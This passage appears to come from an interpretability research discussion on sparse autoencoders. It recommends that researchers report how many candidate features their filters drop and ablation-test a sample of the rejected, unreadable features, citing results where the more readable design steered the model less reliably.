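Researchers can reduce this problem by publishing how many candidates each filter removed and by testing a random sample of the rejects. For example, they could remove a few hundred unreadable features from a network and compare the damage with that from removing equally active readable ones. The antibody results give a reason to do this, since the SAE design with the more readable features was less reliable for steering the model.
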